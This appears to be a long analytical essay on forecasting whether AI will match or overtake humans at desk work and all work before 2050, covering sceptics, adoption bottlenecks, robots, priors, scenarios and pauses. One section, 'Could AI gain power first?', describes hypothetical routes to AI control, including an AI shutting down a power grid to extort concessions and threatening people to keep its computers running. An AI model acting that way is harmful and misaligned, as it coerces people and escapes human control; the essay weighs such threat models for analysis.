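In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He suggested that the gains from making neural networks bigger might already be shrinking, and argued that the networks would need symbolic methods to become trustworthy. Pinker has made similar statements since 2019. Alexander, who is not neutral in this debate, says that Pinker has doubted at each stage that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was.

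The particular failures skeptics pointed to mostly disappeared. In 2022 Marcus noted that language models couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another, but GPT-4 could. In 2023 Pinker mentioned that AI couldn't tell that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Stanford HAI (2026) reported in its yearly AI Index that capabilities were "advancing quickly".

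This record is a good reason to ignore any argument that "AI can't do this today, so it never will", including arguments about clocks. It is weaker evidence against arguments that explain why a weakness should last. Marcus's general complaint about reliability has held up much better than his examples, and AI has improved most in the fields where the point about scoring implies it should.

AI risk advocates argue that failed predictions of doom don't prove the next one wrong, and sceptics can say the same about failed predictions of a stall. If the last four predictions of a stall were wrong, Laplace's rule still gives the next one a 1 in 6 chance of being right, which is far from negligible. Every trend stops eventually, so someone who keeps predicting the end of one will be right at some point, but their predictions won't help anyone work out when it will happen.

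### From "this method" to "no method"

The computer scientist Cal Newport comes closest to saying that nobody is on the way to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written after the Anthropic researchers' posts of September 2026, he says that OpenAI and Anthropic can't build it. "We have no idea how to create such machines," he writes, and if they are possible at all, they are "many, many key technical innovations away". The companies answer that AI will find those innovations itself, which Newport dismisses as a way of avoiding the technical details.

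He is right that nobody has a recipe. But he gives no argument for his number of missing innovations, and he is discussing superintelligence, which is much harder to achieve than matching experts at desk work. Nobody in 2016 had a recipe for a machine that could prove famous conjectures either. METR found that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic, so the idea that AI will help isn't just science fiction, even if the loop never sustains itself.

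Saying that human-level AI is "many innovations away" is a forecast only if you also specify how often innovations arrive. The table shows the chance of getting enough of them in 23 years if they arrive at random, at a steady average rate. All the numbers are invented.

| Major innovations needed | One every 3 years | One every 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 94% |
| 5 | 88% | 49% |
| 10 | 24% | 2% |

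A sceptic who thinks AI needs two more innovations, a model of the world and a way to learn on the job, should expect both before 2050 unless they are much harder than past ones. To be confident that AI won't reach human level by then, the sceptic needs to think that about ten innovations are missing, or have a reason to expect innovations to become much rarer than they have been. They could become rarer if language models disappoint investors and funding collapses for every kind of AI, including LeCun's alternative.

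AI progress has stalled before. AAAI describes several AI "winters", when the field fell out of favour after researchers had promised too much. The two best-known, in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, each lasted less than a decade, and research continued through both. A ten-year winter starting in 2030 would still leave ten years before 2050. But researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since the 1950s, both during winters and between them, without knowing how many steps were left.

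## Would expert-level AI replace human work before 2050?

Even if AI got past these obstacles and matched human experts at practically all desk work in 2035, most people would still go to work the next day. Firms would have to buy the systems and reorganise around them, some laws would still require a human signature, and physical jobs such as plumbing would still need people. Being good at desk work doesn't guarantee the cheap, capable robots that the all-work sense requires, or the control over important decisions that the power sense requires.

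### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a slow transition in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be as far-reaching, but to take decades. In their account, researchers first invent a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into products. Individuals and firms then decide whether to use those products, and organisations and laws gradually adapt. They argue that better AI mostly speeds up the early stages.

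*AI as Normal Technology* uses electricity as its main precedent. According to a summary with the same title, inventors had electric motors in the 1880s, but factories became more productive only in the 1920s. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove every machine through a central shaft. According to Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow*, factory owners couldn't get the full benefit of electricity just by replacing that engine with a big electric motor. They had to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the building around the flow of materials.

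Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes can cause serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' behavior, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's tests, but in real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

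Scott Alexander and his colleagues replied in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the speed of AI adoption will depend on the boldest users, not the most cautious ones. A hospital needs long meetings and millions of dollars to install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor needs no one's permission to ask a chatbot to check a treatment plan. They cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 62% of programmers used AI to write code. They think AI spreads unusually fast because people can use it much as they would an assistant.

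Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that such figures count people who have tried AI, not how much they rely on it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors used AI, but for tasks that included typing up dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That is hard to reconcile with the 76%, unless the two surveys asked very different questions or very different doctors. Both surveys are now too old to be a good guide to use in late 2026.

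The two sides also disagree about whether AI could do the adapting itself. Alexander and his colleagues expect superintelligent AI to remove other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

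I would expect the answer to differ between industries, but that is no reason to leave the dates vague.

 

An AI that matched experts at desk work could redesign a hospital's procedures, transfer its records, train its staff and write its safety documents. These tasks cause most of the delay in such projects, though AI couldn't speed up parliamentary votes. New firms could also build themselves around AI from the start and undercut older ones, which would then have no time to reorganise slowly. If desk-work AI arrived in 2035 and took about 40 years to spread, as electric motors did, it would transform offices in about 2075. If new firms and AI consultants cut that to ten years, the transformation would come by 2045. The shorter delay is more plausible for advertising or bookkeeping than for air traffic control.

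A commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, recalls Narayanan saying he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff this autumn, so he can reasonably say this hasn't happened yet.

### The last steps of a job

Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work, and AI learns to do 90 hours' worth instantly. A person still has to do the other 10, so each worker can finish at most ten times as many projects as before. If AI does 99 hours' worth, the limit is a hundred times as many. In general, the limit is 1/(1 − *a*) times as many, where *a* is the share of the work that AI does.

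The table applies this to a trade that employs 1,000 people.

| Share of the work AI does | Largest rise in output per person | People needed for the same output | People needed for 20 times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 500 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 | 2,000 |
| 99% | 100 times | 10 | 200 |
| 100% | No limit | 0 | 0 |

If AI does 90% of a trade's work, the trade needs a tenth as many workers if customers buy the same amount as before, but twice as many if lower prices lead them to buy 20 times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, think people will keep buying more software. The amount of software has grown about a millionfold, and the number of American programmers has risen from almost none around 1950 to millions. The number of farmers fell, because people can eat only so much. Demand for tax returns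 is similarly limited, because people don't need more of them when the price falls.

More demand can't save human jobs once AI does every step of the work, but Narayanan and Kapoor think people will keep doing some of the steps. They describe software engineering as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which people decide what to build, AI writes most of the code, and people check the result and answer for it. When AI can make a certain kind of decision, they expect people to move on to harder ones.

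That describes software engineering in 2026 well, but it fits poorly with AI that matches experts at practically all desk work. Such an AI would be as good as the engineers at working out what customers need and checking whether a program does it, since both are desk work. The reasons for keeping people would then be law, liability and customers' preferences. Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on these reasons, and argue that societies can choose to keep humans accountable even if the technical barriers disappear.

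The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can do everything a human can do, but better. If it can, he thinks it is almost a tautology that no jobs will be left. This conclusion is too strong, because a country could still insist on human judges, and some parents would pay extra for a human teacher.

The amount of human work that accountability preserves depends on what the accountable person has to do. Suppose the law requires an engineer to sign every bridge design. She can approve a hundred a day if she only has to sign, but if she has to understand each design first, she may need a week for each one, and the country will need many engineers. Competing firms will prefer signing without understanding the design unless inspectors stop them.

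### What the economy shows in late 2026

Software is the best place to look for these bottlenecks, because AI is most capable there and few regulations slow it down. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, which found that AI agents led to about eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software.

The bottleneck calculation gives almost the same result. If writing code used to take a quarter of a developer's time, and AI made that part eight times as fast, output would rise by 28% (1/(0.75 + 0.25/8) ≈ 1.28). A quarter is plausible, since earlier studies found that developers spent from 9% to 61% of their time coding. Lines and releases are crude measures, though, because AI may write longer code than necessary and a release may contain more than it used to.

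Businesses are using AI more without always earning more from it. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, only 37% of 1,719 respondents said AI had contributed to their operating profits, according to Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*. Vinsel (2026) writes in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

Companies have blamed AI for some large layoffs, but this explanation is often unconvincing. The payments company Block credited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and had come under heavy financial pressure. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers admitted they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than a shortage of money.

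Companies blame AI much less often on official forms. Since March 2025, New York has asked firms that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was involved. More than 160 firms filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had done so, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Some firms may have left the box blank to avoid attention, so the true number is probably higher. Some firms also cut jobs in anticipation of AI. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts for this reason, but only 2% had made them because of AI already in use.

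Layoffs are a poor measure because firms can hire fewer people instead. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Their method leaves out the self-employed, so the real slowdown may be smaller. If that gap lasted until 2050, then even without mass layoffs there would be roughly half as many software engineers as there would otherwise have been (0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.48).

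Slower hiring hurts people at the start of their careers most. In an August 2026 update to their research on young workers, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but they did find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. High interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology firms could explain part of the gap.

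All this evidence comes from AI that still needs people for much of the work. It is a good reason to doubt predictions of mass unemployment next year, but we can infer little from it about what employers would do with AI that could handle the whole job.

### Building and training robots

Even an AI that did desk work perfectly would leave physical jobs to people until somebody built enough robots. Alexander and his colleagues concede that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories, though they expect AI to help overcome those barriers. In the much bolder ending of *AI 2027* that Pinker quotes, AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels in about three months.

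Much depends on how fast factories can make robots. Suppose the world needs a billion robots to take over most physical work, and factories make the first million good ones in 2035.

| Growth in production | Year of the billionth robot |
|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 2044 |
| Doubles every year, then levels off at 90 million a year | 2051 |
| Doubles every two years | 2052 |

Ninety million a year is roughly how many motor vehicles the world makes now. To reach a billion robots by 2044, factories would have to make more than 500 million in the final year. But AI could overtake humans in the all-work sense well before then, while millions of people were still doing physical work that a robot could do better and for less.

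Robots also have to learn the work. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's driverless cars, whose development began 20 years ago. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without hurting anyone, while Waymo had to test each stage carefully on real roads. Theahura suggests paying people to record themselves at work and training AI on the recordings. That should help with routine tasks, but the recordings could miss rare emergencies, since an electrician could wear a camera for years without recording a serious fire.

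Testing a robot takes time, however intelligent it is. Suppose a government will license a home-care robot only if it seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours. Even if the robot never injures anyone, the maker needs about three million hours of trials to be 95% confident that it meets the standard. A thousand robots working ten hours a day would take 300 days, and a hundred would take more than eight years. A major redesign might mean starting again. A company with enough robots could therefore test several generations before 2050, but it could not test a new one every week.

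### Can AI learn without experiments?

Alexander quotes Pinker's point that intelligence can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. This applies to far more than robots. A brilliant machine in a sealed room couldn't work out which drug cures a disease. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about drug trials and economic policy, where societies won't allow a huge increase in experiments on people.

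Alexander and his colleagues answered Narayanan and Kapoor by asking how much a system can learn from each observation. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours of practice, so the slow progress of driverless cars can't be due to a fixed limit on how fast anything can learn to drive. They see no reason AI couldn't eventually learn as efficiently as people, or more so. It could also observe far more than any person does, since ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day.

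The comparison with teenagers is a little unfair, because a 16-year-old has already spent years learning how objects and people move. But the reply shows that slow learning in today's AI needn't be permanent. Pinker's limit also applies to people. An AI that read everything human experts have written and watched them work could match them without running many new experiments, so the limit mainly constrains how far AI could surpass them.

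That limit could still be severe. Suppose one in ten drugs that reach a five-year trial works, and AI chooses candidates so well that half of them work. Researchers would need only a fifth as many trials for each successful drug, but every trial would still take five years. The time trials take is a strong objection to the idea that superintelligence would transform medicine in a few months, but a much weaker objection to the idea that AI will do most jobs better than people by 2050.

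### Could AI gain power first?

AI could come to determine most of what happens in the world while nurses and electricians still had jobs, because relatively few people make the most important decisions. If ministers, generals and chief executives almost always followed AI's advice, AI would in effect be making those decisions, even if robots still couldn't rewire a house.

Alexander and his colleagues expect the most important users to be the AI companies themselves, governments and armed forces. They cite a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. Neither figure measures whether officials do what AI recommends. The worry is that competition will push them to do so without checking. A commander who has people check every recommendation may lose to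 one who doesn't, and after ten years nobody may be left who knows how to check them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that people can refuse to hand over control, and can use laws and professional rules to keep humans responsible. A minister who can dismiss an adviser hasn't lost power to them. Executives might also rely on many specialised systems with no single AI in charge, as the commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests. But many separate systems could still determine outcomes if nobody could do without them. That shift could be so gradual that people would struggle to say when it had happened. Its date can't be predicted from trends in test scores, because it depends on what people choose to delegate.

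Cyberattacks are a faster route because they don't require anyone's consent. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is really normal. He accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow effects on jobs but is much more worried about the dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* in November that AI capable of all remote work, or of overthrowing governments, might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, but added that "we also might not" see it.

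Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same abilities. Defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and governments can prepare backups for essential services. Breaking into a system is also much easier than governing a country. An AI that shut down a power grid might be able to extort money or concessions, but people could disconnect equipment, and the AI would still need them to repair the lines and keep its own computers running. It might pay or threaten people to do that work, but until robots can do it, the AI's power would depend on enough people continuing to cooperate.

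## How can the arguments be turned into a probability?

A forecaster can estimate the chance that AI will overtake humans before 2050 by starting with a rough figure based on past failures, adjusting it for what people have learned about AI, and then allowing for events that could interrupt progress. There are 23 years left at the end of 2026. The arithmetic is simple, but the forecaster has to choose several numbers by judgement.

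### Seventy years without success

A prior is the probability someone gives an event before looking at the specific evidence. Laplace's rule, which gave 14% for the next doomsday fear after five failures, can also supply a prior for human-level AI. Suppose each year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, counts as one failed attempt. After 70 failures, the rule gives 2027 a 1 in 72 chance of success. The chance falls slightly with each further failure, so the chance of failing in all 23 years is

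71/72 × 72/73 × … × 93/94 = 71/94 ≈ 0.76.

That leaves about a 24% chance of success before 2050.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) does a similar calculation and explains why the resulting probability is too high. Laplace's rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success. By that rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of human-level AI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurd for a new and very ambitious technology.

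Davidson replaced the 50% with a much smaller figure, based on how long other ambitious technologies and famous mathematical conjectures had taken. His central choice was 1 in 300. Seventy years of failure lower that yearly chance only to 1 in 370, which gives a chance of about 6% over the next 23 years. Starting from 1 in 100 gives 12%, and starting from 1 in 1,000 gives 2%. The result therefore depends far more on the first guess than on the 70 years of failure, which would hardly surprise anyone who had expected the work to take centuries.

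He also doubted that every year should count equally, since a few researchers with slow computers in 1960 were much less likely to succeed than the whole field was in 2020. So he tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as an attempt, and then each 1% increase in the most compute anyone had used to develop an AI system. If that amount of compute grows fivefold in a year, the year contains about 160 attempts. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research and 15% when he counted compute.

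Davidson combined these, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts his figure for 2050 at about 11%. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human at no greater cost, which is close to the desk-work sense of overtaking. He said he set the weights "using intuition", and other choices he found plausible gave figures from 1% to 18% by 2036.

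A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a copy of Epoch AI's explanation, called the method useless because AI research never had a clear "first trial". Davidson replies that trials are only a convenient way to describe how much total effort AGI might take, so nobody has to believe in them literally.

Davidson deliberately left out most of the evidence, which is the more important limit. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports on the number of researchers, the amount of compute and whether AGI existed. That person wouldn't know that AI can write sentences or prove theorems.

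A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update Davidson's 11%, or odds of about 1 to 8, on the past five years of progress. If she thinks that progress was five times as likely in a world where AI overtakes people before 2050 as in one where it doesn't, she multiplies the odds by five and gets 5 to 8, or 38%. A ratio of ten would give 56%, and a ratio of two would give 20%. Nobody can measure this ratio. She should also avoid counting the growth in compute again, since Davidson's estimate already accounts for it.

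### Extraordinary claims

Williams describes a more general reason to start with a low probability, which he calls "default scepticism". Crazy things rarely happen, so extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and the prediction that the largest and fastest transformation in history will happen within a few years is extraordinary. If someone starts at 1 in 100, evidence that multiplies the odds by ten raises their probability to only about 9%.

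This is a good argument against confident forecasts for 2027. It is weaker against the claim that AI will match experts at desk work within the next 23 years, because that claim allows far more time and doesn't require the economy to change suddenly.

People also disagree about which past cases to compare the claim with. *Shots Fired in the Third War of Priors* gives two possible comparisons for predictions of doom: the extinct human species *Homo erectus*, and failed warnings about overpopulation, peak oil and swarms of tiny robots. The 2050 forecast has the same problem. Past predictions of human-level AI have all failed so far, which suggests a low prior, but past claims that machines would never beat people at a particular task have often failed too, which suggests a higher one. No formula can pick the right comparison, so a sensible forecaster tries several and doesn't trust a result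 that depends on only one.

### Yearly and cumulative chances

A small chance each year adds up to a much larger one over 23 years. If the yearly chance stays at *q*, the chance before 2050 is 1 − (1 − *q*)²³.

| Chance each year | Chance before 2050 |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11% |
| 1% | 21% |
| 2.2% | 40% |
| 3% | 50% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 10% | 91% |

Adding 3% for each of 23 years would give 69%, which is too high because each year's 3% chance applies only if the event hasn't already happened.

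The conversion is a useful check on intuition. A 3% chance each year, which may sound remote, amounts to an even chance before 2050. The expert panel's figure of about 40% corresponds to 2.2% a year. Someone who puts the chance before 2050 below 10% must think it averages less than about 1 in 200 a year, which is a very confident view of a field changing this fast.

The yearly chance may change over time, and it probably will if spending on AI slows around 2030. A chance of 7% a year through 2030 and 2% a year afterwards gives a 49% chance before 2050, almost the same as a steady 3% a year. But if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2030, the steady forecast falls to 44% and the other falls to 32%. Two people who roughly agree about 2050 today could therefore be 12 percentage points apart in four years, even if neither changes their assumptions.

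### Mixing scenarios

The arguments about trends, feedback loops and obstacles lead to different futures, and a forecaster can give each future a probability. Suppose there are three. In the first, AI research becomes a self-sustaining loop in which each improvement is enough to produce a bigger one. In the second, the loop fades but present trends continue, though more slowly after 2030. In the third, today's methods stall well short of human experts.

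The next step is to estimate the chance that AI overtakes people at desk work in each future. For illustration, it might be 95% with a self-sustaining loop, 70% if trends continue and 20% after a stall. Two forecasters could accept all three estimates and still disagree about how likely each future is.

| Future | Chance of overtaking before 2050 | Bullish forecaster's weight | Sceptic's weight |
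|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining loop | 95% | 30% | 10% |
| Trends continue | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| Stall | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| **Overall** | | **63%** | **43%** |

The bullish forecaster's total is 0.3 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 63%. The sceptic gets about 43% from the same calculation. The twenty-point gap comes entirely from their different weights, so they would learn much more by arguing about whether the loop will sustain itself and whether present methods will stall than by arguing about whether a self-sustaining loop would lead to expert-level AI.

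The 20% chance after a stall also affects the totals, especially the sceptic's, because the sceptic thinks a stall is more likely than not. If AI needs only a few new ideas, that figure might be 50%, which would raise the sceptic's total to 61%.

New evidence changes the weights. Suppose 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, and both forecasters think this outcome had a 40% chance if the loop sustains itself, 90% if trends continue and 100% if AI stalls. If nothing else changes, the bullish forecaster's total falls to about 55% and the sceptic's to 38%. Both should lower their estimates, but by much less than the twenty points that separated them.

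For the all-work sense of overtaking, the weights can stay the same, but the chances within each future have to fall because companies also need time to develop cheap, safe robots. Desk-work AI would have almost two decades to help with that if it arrived in 2031, but only about three years if it arrived in 2046, so the chance should fall more steeply in the slower futures. If the chances are 75% for the loop, 40% for continued trends and 5% for a stall, the bullish forecaster gets 40% and the sceptic about 23%. Someone can therefore reasonably expect AI to overtake humans at desk work before 2050 and still think it probably won't overtake them at all work by then.

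### Slowdowns, wars and shortages

These totals still leave out deliberate slowdowns and disasters, as most published timelines do. Lifland and colleagues, for example, assume no "substantial" slowdown in their forecast for 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 75% chance by 2045. He says in a footnote that this assumes no catastrophe such as nuclear war and no international pause.

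Yet Alexander also sees about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes too powerful for people to stop, and he thinks a good one could delay AI by 20 to 50 years. Some of those pauses would come after AI could already do most knowledge work. If half of the 40% covers pauses that start before that point and last beyond 2049, the overall chance would be a little over 60%, compared with the nearly 80% chance before 2050 that his figures imply without a pause. The reduction might be smaller, because he thinks pauses are more likely if AI takes longer to arrive, and in some of those cases it would have arrived too late for 2050 even without a pause.

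Slowdowns became a practical possibility in the autumn of 2026. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other on 12 September. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei promised a longer delay if security hadn't improved enough by January.

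Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The administration's own agreement with AI companies is milder. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists deadlines for hiring auditors and setting internal controls, but no limit on the speed of development.

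A six-week delay could push an AI milestone from December 2027 to January 2028, but it would hardly affect whether AI overtakes humans before 2050. Repeated pauses matter more. Suppose a company builds a new generation of AI every six months, and a mandatory pause adds three months each time. Progress then takes one and a half times as long, so a milestone due at the end of 2034 arrives at the end of 2038. Anything due by early 2042 would still arrive before 2050. The real delay would probably be shorter, since researchers could do other work during the pauses.

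The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a single, longer pause. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes it as an agreement between the United States and China to stop the most advanced research for a couple of years. If the yearly chance of AI overtaking people is 3%, removing two years of that risk lowers the total chance before 2050 from 50% to 47%.

Only a slowdown lasting decades would change the forecast for 2050 much, and that would be hard to organise. Employees of AI companies warned in their July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. A serious accident could make governments much more willing to try.

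War and disaster could slow AI without anyone intending it. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a blockade or a severe earthquake there could set the industry back by years. Isshiki explains that the AI Futures Project's model has included limits on electricity, data-centre construction and chip supply since December 2025, but allowing for slow growth in supply doesn't account for a sudden loss of it. War could also speed up parts of AI development if governments spent heavily on military systems.

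In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) reports one estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts, puts it at 8.5% by 2050. That figure covers catastrophes from any cause, including AI, nuclear war, viruses and asteroids, but leaves out smaller shocks, such as a blockade that stops chip exports without killing many people.

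The next table adjusts the desk-work totals for possible interruptions. All the probabilities are again invented. A lost decade is assumed to remove ten of the 23 years, with the yearly chance held constant.

| Case | Chance of the case | Bullish forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No major interruption | 75% | 63% | 43% |
| Deliberate slowdown lasting decades | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| War or chip shortage costing ten years | 10% | 43% | 27% |
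| **Overall chance before 2050** | | **53%** | **36%** |

The interruptions lower the bullish forecast by ten percentage points and the sceptical one by seven. These reductions matter, but they are smaller than the gap between the two forecasts.

### Are these numbers meaningless?

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, objects to making such forecasts at all. In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026), she writes that predictions are "at best" educated guesses and are more often delusions or attempts to gain power. If people believe an executive who says his product is the future, they buy it and help make the prediction come true. She advises asking who is making a prediction, what evidence supports it and who benefits if people believe it.

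Her book also argues that AI forecasts are "all over the place because we are clueless", The Irish Times reports. Nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, while the estimate in another study, which included 89 superforecasters, was a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The different deadlines and definitions can explain only part of the gap.

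Véliz is right that the numbers are guesses, and so are the weights in the scenario table. But some guesses are better supported than others, as she implies when she says the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi makes the stronger claim that there is no rational basis for concern that AI will become smarter than people, because nobody can specify the steps by which machines would build such AI. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that the same argument would rule out concern about any technology that doesn't exist yet. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows that not knowing how to build something is a poor reason to put its probability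 near zero. It doesn't show that smarter-than-human AI is close, and physicists have also spent decades waiting for commercial fusion power.

People also have to make decisions that depend on how likely AI is to overtake them. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion preparing for the loss of office jobs. The preparation will save $5 billion if AI overtakes people at desk work before 2050 and nothing if it doesn't. Spending the money makes sense if the chance is above 20%. A minister who refuses to give a number still has to spend the money or keep it, and keeping it makes sense only if the chance is below 20%. She doesn't need to know whether 36% or 53% is right, because spending the money makes sense at either figure.

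Sarma and colleagues point out that military planners prepare for plausible and dangerous events without first agreeing on their probability. They also want forecasters to say how different policies would change the outcome, since an official can't decide what to do from a 20% probability alone. Harford describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but didn't think seriously about whether people would get it from laptops and games consoles instead. Correctly predicting when expert-level AI will arrive could be just as unhelpful to a government that hadn't considered who would own it.

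Forecasts can also be scored once the result is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal by 2025 and scored about 0.95 on that question, which is terrible. Experts gave it 8.6% and scored slightly better, at 0.84. If AI had failed, the superforecasters' score would have been almost perfect, so judging who forecasts well requires an average over many questions.

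Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, experts had done somewhat better, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Todd himself expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but by his figures it reached 94% in September. He and most other forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. People who underestimated test scores may therefore have been about right on how quickly AI would change the economy.

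Forecasting scores from the past 18 months can show whose methods work over short periods, but not who is right about 2050. Forecasters can make longer forecasts easier to check by predicting milestones along the way.

A slowdown can make a conditional forecast impossible to score. If no Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, Lifland and colleagues could say that Anthropic's six-week delay, or a later pause, broke their condition that there be no "substantial" slowdown. Sceptics could answer that six weeks was not substantial. The forecasters can avoid that argument by saying now how long a delay must last to count.
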